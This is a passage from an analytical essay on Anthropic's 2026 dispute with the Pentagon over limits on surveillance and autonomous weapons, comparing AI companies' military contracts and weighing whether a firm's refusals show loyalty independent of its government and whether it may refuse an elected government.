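| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Uses allowed by Anthropic's policy | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Built in by training; no access after delivery |
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
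| Google (reported) | "any lawful government purpose" | "should not be used" for it without appropriate human oversight | "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| xAI | "all lawful use" | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's restriction on weapons adds almost nothing to existing rules, because it applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack.

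OpenAI says the contract will keep applying today's laws and policies even if the government later relaxes them. The published wording supports this only in part. The testing requirement cites the 2023 version of the directive by date, but the sentence about human control refers to policy without a date, and a government lawyer could read that as whatever policy is in force at the time.

The company also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device, and its models run only in the cloud. That is an obstacle for a drone that loses radio contact, but less of an obstacle for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle take instructions from a model elsewhere.

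OpenAI won more on surveillance, though not at first. The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied even that limit to existing law. These terms did not address Amodei's complaint about data the government can lawfully buy. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

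The addition probably restricts the Pentagon beyond existing law, but it has gaps. It applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover Americans' data that turns up in other work. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which officials might take to mean that any lawful surveillance is allowed. Still, the Pentagon agreed in writing to limit the practice Amodei had warned about, and did so on the same date that appears on Michael's memorandum calling Anthropic a security risk.

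OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models itself, retains "full discretion" over their safety filters, which it can update, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic could do none of this once it had delivered Claude. OpenAI is therefore better placed than Anthropic was to interrupt a military task, the danger the Pentagon cited when it blacklisted Anthropic.

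Quartz concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought functionally similar terms and that politics most likely explains why the government rewarded OpenAI and punished Anthropic. It notes that OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee, while Anthropic had hired former Biden officials and lobbied for AI regulation. These facts suggest a motive but don't prove it. The contracts also differed. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's principle and negotiated exceptions, most of which repeat existing rules, while Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply whatever the law said.

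Google appears to have accepted weaker terms. Under the reported contract, both parties agree that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not" in a contract, and the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the government can also have the filters adjusted, Google can only hope that officials will honour a statement of intent.

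### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for national security work that look much closer to Anthropic's position. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and decisions about the use of force made "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". They go further than Anthropic did in one respect, because they cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, while Anthropic's surveillance limit mentioned only Americans.

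The definitions weaken both bans. OpenAI describes the surveillance it opposes as "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a programme with legal authority and some internal limits might be acceptable. On weapons, the principles do not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". Commanders could choose the type of target, the area and the duration, and let the system attack within those bounds. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons seems to cover many such systems.

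The principles also bind the Pentagon less than a contract would. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that they apply to its existing military work, but the Pentagon did not sign them and OpenAI can revise them. They publicly state what the company will decline to support, so employees and journalists can cite them if it later does otherwise. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. That is OpenAI's own summary, and the clause it published in February contains a narrower prohibition.

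Public pressure seems to have influenced OpenAI more than Google. After OpenAI announced its deal, users protested by downloading Anthropic's app, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI published the contract details under this pressure. The stronger surveillance clause followed within days. OpenAI also told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. Before publishing the July principles, OpenAI held listening sessions for its staff.

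Google's employees failed to stop its classified deal. Kent Walker answered their letter in an internal memo saying that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days, according to Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google repeated Anthropic's concerns in public but reportedly signed terms that did little to prevent either use.

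### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million and its place in classified military work. Some of the Pentagon's suppliers also dropped Claude. The managing partner of J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

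These losses were small for the company as a whole. Government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its share offering, as reported by Reuters in Mint (*Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). The larger danger was that ordinary businesses would avoid a supplier their government had called a security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions.

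These warnings don't measure what has actually happened. A company selling shares has good reason to list every risk, because investors can sue over those it leaves out. In March, when Anthropic needed to keep its customers calm, Amodei told them that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company began trading on 19 November after raising about $81.3 billion, roughly 400 times the maximum value of the lost Pentagon agreement, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, before the break with the Pentagon. A CNBC interviewer put its value on the first day of trading at almost $2 trillion, about five times as much. The rise makes it difficult to argue that the blacklisting crippled Anthropic, but it does not show that the refusal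 helped, because demand for AI may have raised the company's value by far more than any political dispute could have reduced it.

The day after the listing, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that the shares, sold at $83, closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at around $87.63 the next morning. They had been falling since opening at $111.50, so Michael's remarks cannot explain the whole decline.

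Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two limits the company had defended in February. He may have been referring to the ordinary commercial terms that apply to defence contractors, which would be a real inconvenience for weapons makers.

Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor failed. SpaceX is one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its owner, Elon Musk, called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February. A judge suspended Hegseth's order, and on 6 May, five days after the Pentagon announced its agreement with SpaceX, Anthropic said it would rent all the computing capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. By November the two companies had signed agreements under which Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion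 by the end of 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027, so the total may be much lower.

The refusal won Anthropic at least some customers. In the days after OpenAI's deal, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. The ranking reflects a burst of downloads and does not show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

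The government also showed that it could harm Anthropic more through other powers. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer to ensure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. The restrictions interrupted all of Anthropic's business in those models, which the loss of its military contracts had not done. The prospectus lists this episode beside the Pentagon dispute, but that does not establish that officials were retaliating.

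### Mythos and the response in Congress

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology while it was removing Claude. Mythos, the company's most advanced line of models, is unusually good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, not just the Pentagon. A source told the BBC that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. TVN24 reports that by early October Trump had met Amodei twice in one week.

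Asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, even Michael left room for some continued use, saying "not for sort of war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. Officials could move document analysis and targeting support to ChatGPT or Grok, but they evidently found Mythos harder to replace. That gave Anthropic some influence that Google had lacked when it left Maven, although Anthropic had not made access to Mythos conditional on the Pentagon accepting its limits.

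The dispute led to demands in Congress for information about the new contracts. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told legislators little about the agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She requested their full text and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the department used AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, and how it checked targets that AI had suggested. She wanted answers by 20 July.

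Her questions were reasonable whether or not one agrees with Anthropic. The Pentagon's best argument against the company was that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use AI, and Congress can't do that without seeing the contracts.

OpenAI said in its July post that it supported legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not name a bill. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to restrict. Warren said in July that the main restraint on autonomous weapons was a Pentagon directive, which the department could rewrite without a vote in Congress.

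## What a refusal reveals about a firm's loyalty

Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop its two limits. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic would also stand up to Washington for anyone else who depended on its models. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The firm refused something its home government wanted.
2. Refusing was costly.
3. A firm without independent loyalty would have complied.
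4. Therefore the firm has independent loyalty.

The claim about cost is meant to make it believable that an ordinary company would have complied, which is much harder to establish than the refusal itself. The conclusion doesn't strictly need that claim.

### How much the firms refused

All seven firms refused something, but often less than the headlines suggested. Qwest and Yahoo objected to helping without a court order, Microsoft withheld only the emails stored in Ireland, and Anthropic agreed to most of what the Pentagon asked. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute in the emails that came out in court as one over guardrails, not over whether the military should have Claude. A narrow refusal can be sincere, but it shows only what the firm would not do on that occasion.

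What a refusal shows about a firm also depends on who made the decision. Levison owned Lavabit and could close it himself. Google's managers gave up Project Maven only because their employees objected. The withdrawal was therefore good evidence about the company's workforce and the market for AI specialists, but not about how the company would behave once either changed.

### What refusing cost

For this argument, a refusal is costly if managers expected to lose more by refusing than by complying. The firm's actual losses are only a rough guide to those expectations. Yahoo never paid the fines the government requested, and the contempt finding against Microsoft was a formality. Apple risked angering many Americans, but building GovtOS might have driven away other customers. Levison lost his whole business, but he had little to gain by staying open, because a service that relied on encryption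 was worth much less once the FBI had its keys.

The two-year Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when Anthropic refused, so the whole agreement was worth about four days' revenue at that rate.

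But Anthropic stood to lose much more than the agreement if Hegseth carried out his ultimatum. It later claimed that its exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in missed business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded it damages. Meanwhile, other government customers were buying more. In October Anthropic announced a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. By its own count, weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February.

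Anthropic took a serious risk, whatever its final losses. After Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The statement alone would be weak evidence of commitment, but Anthropic had already turned down the chance to avoid the penalty by signing.

### How often an ordinary company would refuse

A refusal can make a firm's loyalty more probable but can't prove it, because companies with no special loyalty sometimes refuse their governments too. How much more probable depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a loyal firm would refuse divided by the chance that a merely commercial firm would.

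Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 firms have independent loyalty and refuse a certain kind of demand 80 per cent of the time. The other 80 are merely commercial and refuse it 40 per cent of the time. Then 16 loyal firms and 32 commercial firms refuse, so the probability that a refusing firm is loyal is 16 in 48, or 33 per cent, up from 20 per cent before an outsider saw it refuse. If commercial firms refuse only 5 per cent of the time, just four of them refuse, and the probability rises to 16 in 20, or 80 per cent.

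The same calculation is quicker in odds, because the odds after a refusal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 2 turns that into 2 to 4, and a ratio of 16 turns it into 16 to 4.

| How often a commercial firm refuses | Likelihood ratio | Chance of loyalty after a refusal | Chance of loyalty after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
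| 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 16 | 80% | 5% |

If commercial firms refuse as often as loyal ones, an outsider learns nothing about a firm's loyalty from its refusal. The outsider's starting estimate matters too. If loyal firms were 16 times as likely to refuse as commercial ones, a sceptic who thought only 5 per cent of firms were loyal would put the chance that a firm was loyal at 46 per cent after it refused.

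Repeated refusals by one company add less evidence than they seem to. Two refusals with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the probability from 20 to 50 per cent if they were independent. But if Apple resisted the FBI in 2016 because customers value secure phones, it had the same reason in 2020, so its refusal over the Pensacola gunman's phones adds little evidence.

Seven cases are too few to estimate these chances reliably, but comparing companies that received similar demands helps. Qwest was the only one of four large telephone companies that reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records. Of the four AI developers that won $200 million agreements in 2025, only Anthropic is known to have rejected the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms outright. Most companies in these two groups complied, which suggests a fairly high ratio for the ones that didn't. The comparison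 is imperfect because when all of a company's rivals comply, refusing can be a way to attract customers who dislike what the rivals did.

The ratio is probably lower for Microsoft and Apple, because they went to court after the Snowden disclosures had made resistance good for business.

### Motives that can look like loyalty

Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) gives the fullest account of why companies resist surveillance. According to Lawfare, he was working at the Justice Department when he posted the article, so he was not writing as the companies' advocate. He argues that they make their products harder to search, stop cooperating voluntarily, turn to "minimal compliance and aggressive litigation", and rally legislators and the public to their side. On his account, resistance is ordinary behaviour for a company that makes its money from other people's data.

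Google's early figures fit that account. It provided data in 93 per cent of American requests in the first half of 2010 but only 83 per cent in the first half of 2013, according to MPR News' *Governments mining Google for more personal data* (2013). Snowden's disclosures came too late to explain much of the change. Google believed governments often lacked a legal basis for their requests.

Rozenshtein's argument doesn't easily apply to military sales. An email company has a financial incentive to resist surveillance, and because it doesn't depend on the police for revenue, it loses little by disputing a warrant. But a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms loses a sale, which gives it a financial incentive to comply. Google's and Anthropic's refusals therefore need another explanation, though the motive may still be selfish.

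The wish to keep foreign customers explains a good deal of what Microsoft and Apple did, because both earn much of their money abroad and both defended something that foreign buyers wanted. It does not explain Anthropic's position well, because a company trying to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to choose a surveillance limit that protected only Americans.

Protecting its brand is a more serious possible motive for Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful AI developer. It warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the risks in the prospectus. If the company had deleted both limits under pressure, customers and journalists would have noticed. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that public use of Claude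 surged after the government acted, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, because the Pentagon was threatening to drive its business customers away.

Investors may reward caution less than app users do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he's right, the prospectus weakens the idea that principle is simply good marketing for Anthropic. It also gives reason to wonder whether the company would make the same choice now that it has public shareholders.

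Staff retention decided the Maven case. It may have mattered at Anthropic too, since people who joined a company because of its mission might leave if it abandoned that mission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California mentions no staff revolt in its account of the negotiations. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Managers would have acted the same way whether they believed this themselves or feared losing employees who did.

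Legal caution fits the refusals by Qwest and Yahoo best, although Yahoo kept refusing after a judge had ordered it to comply, which caution did not require. Caution does not explain Anthropic's refusal, which exposed the company to much more legal trouble than signing would have.

A political motive is less likely. Anthropic set its limits before Trump returned to office, and in October 2026 it was offering his administration a discount. A company that simply wanted to obstruct the president would not have worked so hard to keep selling to his government.

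A manager can also sincerely believe in a rule that attracts customers, and outsiders can tell whether principle or profit is the stronger motive only when the two conflict. Yahoo's secret lawsuit came closer to such a conflict than Apple's public one, because it could not win Yahoo any customers. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 also came close, since complying would have removed an immediate and serious threat. Concern for its brand is a plausible part of the explanation, but Anthropic's refusal is still better evidence of a motive other than profit than anything Microsoft or Apple did.

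### Refusals and compliance that nobody sees

The well-known refusals are not a fair sample. Outsiders learn of a dispute when a company announces it, a court unseals it or someone leaks it. Yahoo's customers did not learn about its case for more than six years. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents that became public only because The Intercept sued for them. They show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms in January 2026, or the Pentagon had quietly dropped them, few people would have known about the disagreement.

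Secrecy can make companies look better or worse than they are. ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year* reports that Microsoft told a congressional hearing it had been receiving up to 3,500 secret demands a year, and that it rejected or challenged many because they lacked legal justification. Microsoft gets no public credit for refusals it is not allowed to describe. But secrecy also hides compliance, and a company has more reason to publicise a refusal than a concession.

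A firm can also give way before the government issues any order. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*. OpenAI gave this reason openly, though another company might have agreed and blamed the delay on testing.

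Governments add to the distortion by choosing whom to ask. Officials who expect one supplier to refuse may go straight to another, so the company most likely to refuse may never face a demand. Prosecutors also choose which disputes to fight in public. The FBI fought Apple over a dead terrorist's phone, a case in which the public was likely to side with the government.

Companies' reports on data requests show how unusual the famous refusals are. The most recent ones with disclosure figures cover July to December 2025. Apple received 16,809 American requests for account data and provided some data in 91 per cent of cases. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* covers police requests about consumers worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar counts, with separate totals for content (such as users' conversations) and other data (such as names and email addresses). The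 table combines the two totals and leaves out emergency requests.

| Company | What it counted | Requests | Provided some data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | US requests for account data | 16,809 | 91% |
| Microsoft | Worldwide requests about consumers | 27,412 | 66% |
| OpenAI | Requests for content or other user data | 299 | 70% |
| Anthropic | Requests for content or other user data | 22 | 41% |

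These percentages are a poor measure of the companies' courage, since Anthropic's total is tiny and a company may provide nothing because it has nothing. Microsoft found no data in 13 per cent of cases and rejected 21 per cent of the requests. Apple challenged or rejected 18 per cent of its American requests, wholly or partly. Only about 9 per cent ended with no data at all, so investigators still received some data from at least half of those Apple challenged or rejected. Most of this resistance seems to consist of checking paperwork and narrowing overly broad requests.

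Routine compliance is weak evidence of disloyalty. A warrant may concern someone who has robbed or threatened other Apple customers, and most people would want Apple to obey it. Apple also voluntarily gave data in response to 75 per cent of the 1,143 emergency requests it received from American agencies. Such requests often involve a missing person or a danger to someone's life, so a company that refused them all would protect some of its users by putting other people at risk.

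Apple disputes its own government's requests far more often than China's. In the same six months it challenged three of 441 account requests from mainland China, less than 1 per cent. American law may give the company more grounds to object, and Chinese officials may have made fewer mistakes. Either way, a firm does not always defer most to its home government.

AI companies still receive few government requests for user data, but the number is growing fast. OpenAI counted 71 in the second half of 2024, including one emergency request. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 that add up to 794. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their plans, so these companies will have much more to hand over, and many more chances to object, than they did at the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

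Intelligence demands are harder to examine. Apple reports that orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covered between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts in the second half of 2025. Microsoft reports between 33,500 and 33,999 for the first half of that year. The law lets companies publish only ranges like these, and Microsoft says a company may never reveal that it received a particular order. Part of the Act allows surveillance only of foreigners outside the United States, so many of the accounts probably belong to people who can't vote in American elections. A steward of advanced AI would most need to protect the interests of such people, but outsiders can't tell how often any company has objected on their behalf.

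### Whom the refusals protected

A firm can be loyal to its customers, the people of its country, a principle or humanity as a whole. These loyalties often lead to the same decision, but a steward loyal only to its customers or its country would disappoint most of the world.

Microsoft and Apple defended their customers, including those abroad, but people who used neither company's services gained little from either case. Microsoft's protection was also temporary. In the second half of 2025, it received 115 American warrants for consumer content stored outside the United States. In the same period, Microsoft says it gave American investigators content belonging to three foreign organisations that stored it abroad, one of them in Europe.

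Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, whether or not they were customers, but gave foreigners no protection. The company justified the limit by saying that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates "fundamental rights", and if those rights are fundamental, foreigners presumably have them too. It may have thought that a wider ban would be impossible to negotiate, or that spying on other countries is a legitimate part of defending a democracy. Most governments accept some foreign espionage while restricting surveillance at home.

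The US District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that Anthropic had a technical reason for the surveillance limit, because it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". The limit is therefore partly a warning about the product's defects, like the company's objection to autonomous weapons.

The weapons limit could have protected foreigners, since they are the people American weapons are most likely to hit. Harris and Cho quote Anthropic as writing that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger "America’s warfighters and civilians". It is unclear whether this included foreign civilians. Because the objection rests largely on reliability, it would weaken as the models improved. Refusing to let software decide whom to kill, however accurate it became, would be defending a principle,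 but Anthropic said it was willing to help make the weapons work.

A firm can be loyal to a principle without being loyal to humanity as a whole. Amodei's stated principle is that democracies should have the best AI to defend themselves. He may well be right that this would leave most people better off. But a firm that held this principle would side with the United States and its allies in most conflicts, and would resist the US government mainly when it threatened democracy. Citizens of countries that the United States regarded as enemies could expect little from such a firm.

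Google's employees came closest to defending strangers, because the people most at risk from better analysis of drone footage were foreigners who had never bought anything from Google. But the employees were acting against their own managers, and Google gave up little money at the time, so the case provides little evidence of what the company itself would sacrifice for foreigners.

In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign users of advanced AI. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models or face licensing restrictions, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. The government may have had good reasons it could not share. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue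 against the decision, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, and foreign customers lost access. A loyal firm and a merely commercial one would probably both have obeyed a legal order for that long, so by the reasoning in the example above, Anthropic's compliance barely changes the odds that it is loyal.

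## Whether a private firm is entitled to refuse an elected government

Looking for a firm whose loyalty is independent of its government makes sense only if a firm should sometimes refuse that government. The Pentagon's defenders think a military supplier almost never should. If they are right, a firm willing to defy its home government would be dangerous, however good its intentions.

### The democratic objection

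Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget or summon its secretary. Voters and Congress have no such power over a company's chief executive, who answers to a board and shareholders. When officials and executives disagree about how the armed forces should fight, the decision should belong to the people voters can punish for getting it wrong. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in April 2026 that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

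The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, developed the argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) objected to putting national defence under a "private permission structure". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, her colleague Thayer (2026) conceded that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

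Thayer's version is better than the complaint that Anthropic was unpatriotic, because it would apply even to a well-meaning supplier. An army that has built its work around one product can't replace it quickly, and until it does, the supplier's terms limit what the army can do. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models might shut down and make operations fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also had evidence that Anthropic had once said a potential Pentagon operation would breach Claude's terms of use. Any supplier may tell a customer what the contract forbids, but here the customer was planning a military operation and the supplier was interpreting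 a policy it had written itself.

People who admire Anthropic's limits might object if an executive they distrust had the same power. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had declined an emergency request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. He may have been right, but neither Ukrainians nor Americans could vote him out if he was wrong.

Anthropic's warnings about AI strengthen the objection. Foretek (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world. If the technology is that dangerous, it seems odd to let a company decide who may use it and how. But the same warnings are a reason to be cautious about how an army uses it.

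### The freedom to decline a sale

Anthropic had far more outside support. On 22 April 2026 alone, its supporters filed 15 briefs in the Washington appeal, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Technology companies had their own reasons to oppose the blacklisting, so the number of briefs is weak evidence. But the supporters also included civil liberties groups, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and Alan Rozenshtein, the scholar of surveillance intermediaries.

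Several of them claimed much less for Anthropic than a right to overrule the military. In the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), a group of former national security officials wrote that the company may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses", just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. Nearly 150 former judges, appointed by presidents and governors of both parties, observed that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", the Texas television station KVIA reported. Thayer would agree with both statements. He disagrees with the former officials about what a company may do once the military depends on its product, and about what the government may do to that company.

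TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), from four technology trade associations, supplies material for a democratic defence of a firm's right to refuse. Since 1994 Congress has required federal agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Agencies have traditionally bought them on ordinary commercial terms, adding only clauses that the law requires or that fit normal business practice. Elected legislators therefore chose a system in which sellers help to set the terms. Hegseth, a presidential appointee, tried to change those terms for AI with a memorandum. If Congress thinks the armed forces must have a product, it can pass a law obliging companies to provide it. Until it does, a company that declines a contract is using a freedom that elected legislators left it.

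The associations also gave Thayer some unintended support. To show how much the blacklisting would cost, they explained that contractors use Claude to write and test software, and often can't tell afterwards which code it wrote. A product that is so hard to remove gives its maker real power over its customers. But the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits when it began using Claude, and it could have avoided much of the problem by keeping a second supplier ready. The objection would be far stronger against a company that added a new restriction in the middle of a war. Judge Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that a contractor that enforces its limits openly does not pose the kind of danger the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

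The former military leaders are useful witnesses because some of them ran the services that would suffer if a supplier failed them. Newsday (2026) counted 22 who backed Anthropic in the California case, including former secretaries of the army, navy and air force. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* reports that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a separate letter arguing that the government should use supply-chain designations against companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". Someone could accept this argument against punishing Anthropic and still want the Pentagon to buy only models without usage limits.

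### Courts, gaps in the law and faulty products

Elections are a weak check on decisions that voters never hear about. The former judges therefore stressed the role of the courts and argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review, according to their lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026). Judges can stop officials who exceed the powers that Congress gave them. But courts are slow, and judges can disagree, as they did about Anthropic. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

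A court also needs someone to bring it a dispute. If Anthropic had quietly signed the Pentagon's terms, no judge would have examined the matter, and fewer legislators would have asked whether the military analyses purchased data about Americans. A refusal can therefore give elected representatives a chance to decide what officials would otherwise have decided for them.

A firm's freedom to refuse matters most when technology has moved faster than the law. Congress never decided whether agencies should use AI to combine purchased records about Americans, so a company that declines to help until legislators have considered the question is not overruling the voters. If Congress debated the practice and openly approved it, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer claim to be waiting for the legislature.

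Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars who stressed that they did not speak for the Church, defended the limits themselves. They wrote that a use of technology can be legal but wrong. In the just war tradition, a person must judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military purpose and respects the immunity of non-combatants. The scholars consider these practical judgements that a machine can't make by matching patterns, so they would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. Charles Camosy, one of the 14, called war "a human activity" in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

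Anthropic made a more modest objection to autonomous weapons, which was that current models make too many mistakes. The scholars agreed, and mentioned for comparison that Waymo expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. A developer that knows about such faults should warn the buyer. The Pentagon can accept the risk for its own troops, but not for civilians near the target. A manufacturer that expects its product to kill bystanders by mistake has good reason to withhold it, even if generals know far more about war.

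Some supporters have treated Anthropic's refusal as a matter of conscience. *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic* (2026) suggests that a federal law on religious freedom might protect it, because the Supreme Court held in the Hobby Lobby case that a for-profit corporation could claim such protection. The comparison is weak because the family that controlled Hobby Lobby objected on religious grounds, whereas Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical.

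### Microsoft's "Digital Switzerland"

A different defence is Brad Smith's idea of a "Digital Switzerland", in which a company justifies its refusals by treating all governments alike. He proposed it in February 2017 together with a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which states would promise not to attack civilians' computer systems in peacetime. Refusing because of a promise to help no government attack customers is less arbitrary than refusing because an executive objects to a particular operation, since every government knows the promise in advance.

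Eichensehr's *Digital Switzerlands* (2019) identifies two claims in the comparison of technology companies to Switzerland: that companies are governments' equals and that they are in some sense neutral. Eichensehr describes governments, companies and users as a triangle in which alliances shift. A company may side with its users against a government, as Microsoft did over the emails in Ireland, or with a government against its users, as the telephone carriers reportedly did after 2001. She therefore asks whether users benefit when companies become rival centres of power, and warns that a company trying to stay neutral may do nothing while a government attacks its users.

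Because of that danger, a company can't always be both neutral and a counterweight to governments. A neutral company refuses to help any government attack its customers, while a counterweight takes the customers' side against whichever government threatens them. Microsoft has not been consistently neutral. It backed Anthropic in court in March 2026, and two months later it joined the companies supplying AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic never claimed to be neutral, since Amodei wanted democracies to have the best AI. Its refusal makes more sense as an attempt to be a counterweight. That is easiest to justify where elections and courts offer people little protection, and how much they offer depends a great deal on the kind of order a company receives.

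### A lawful order with majority support

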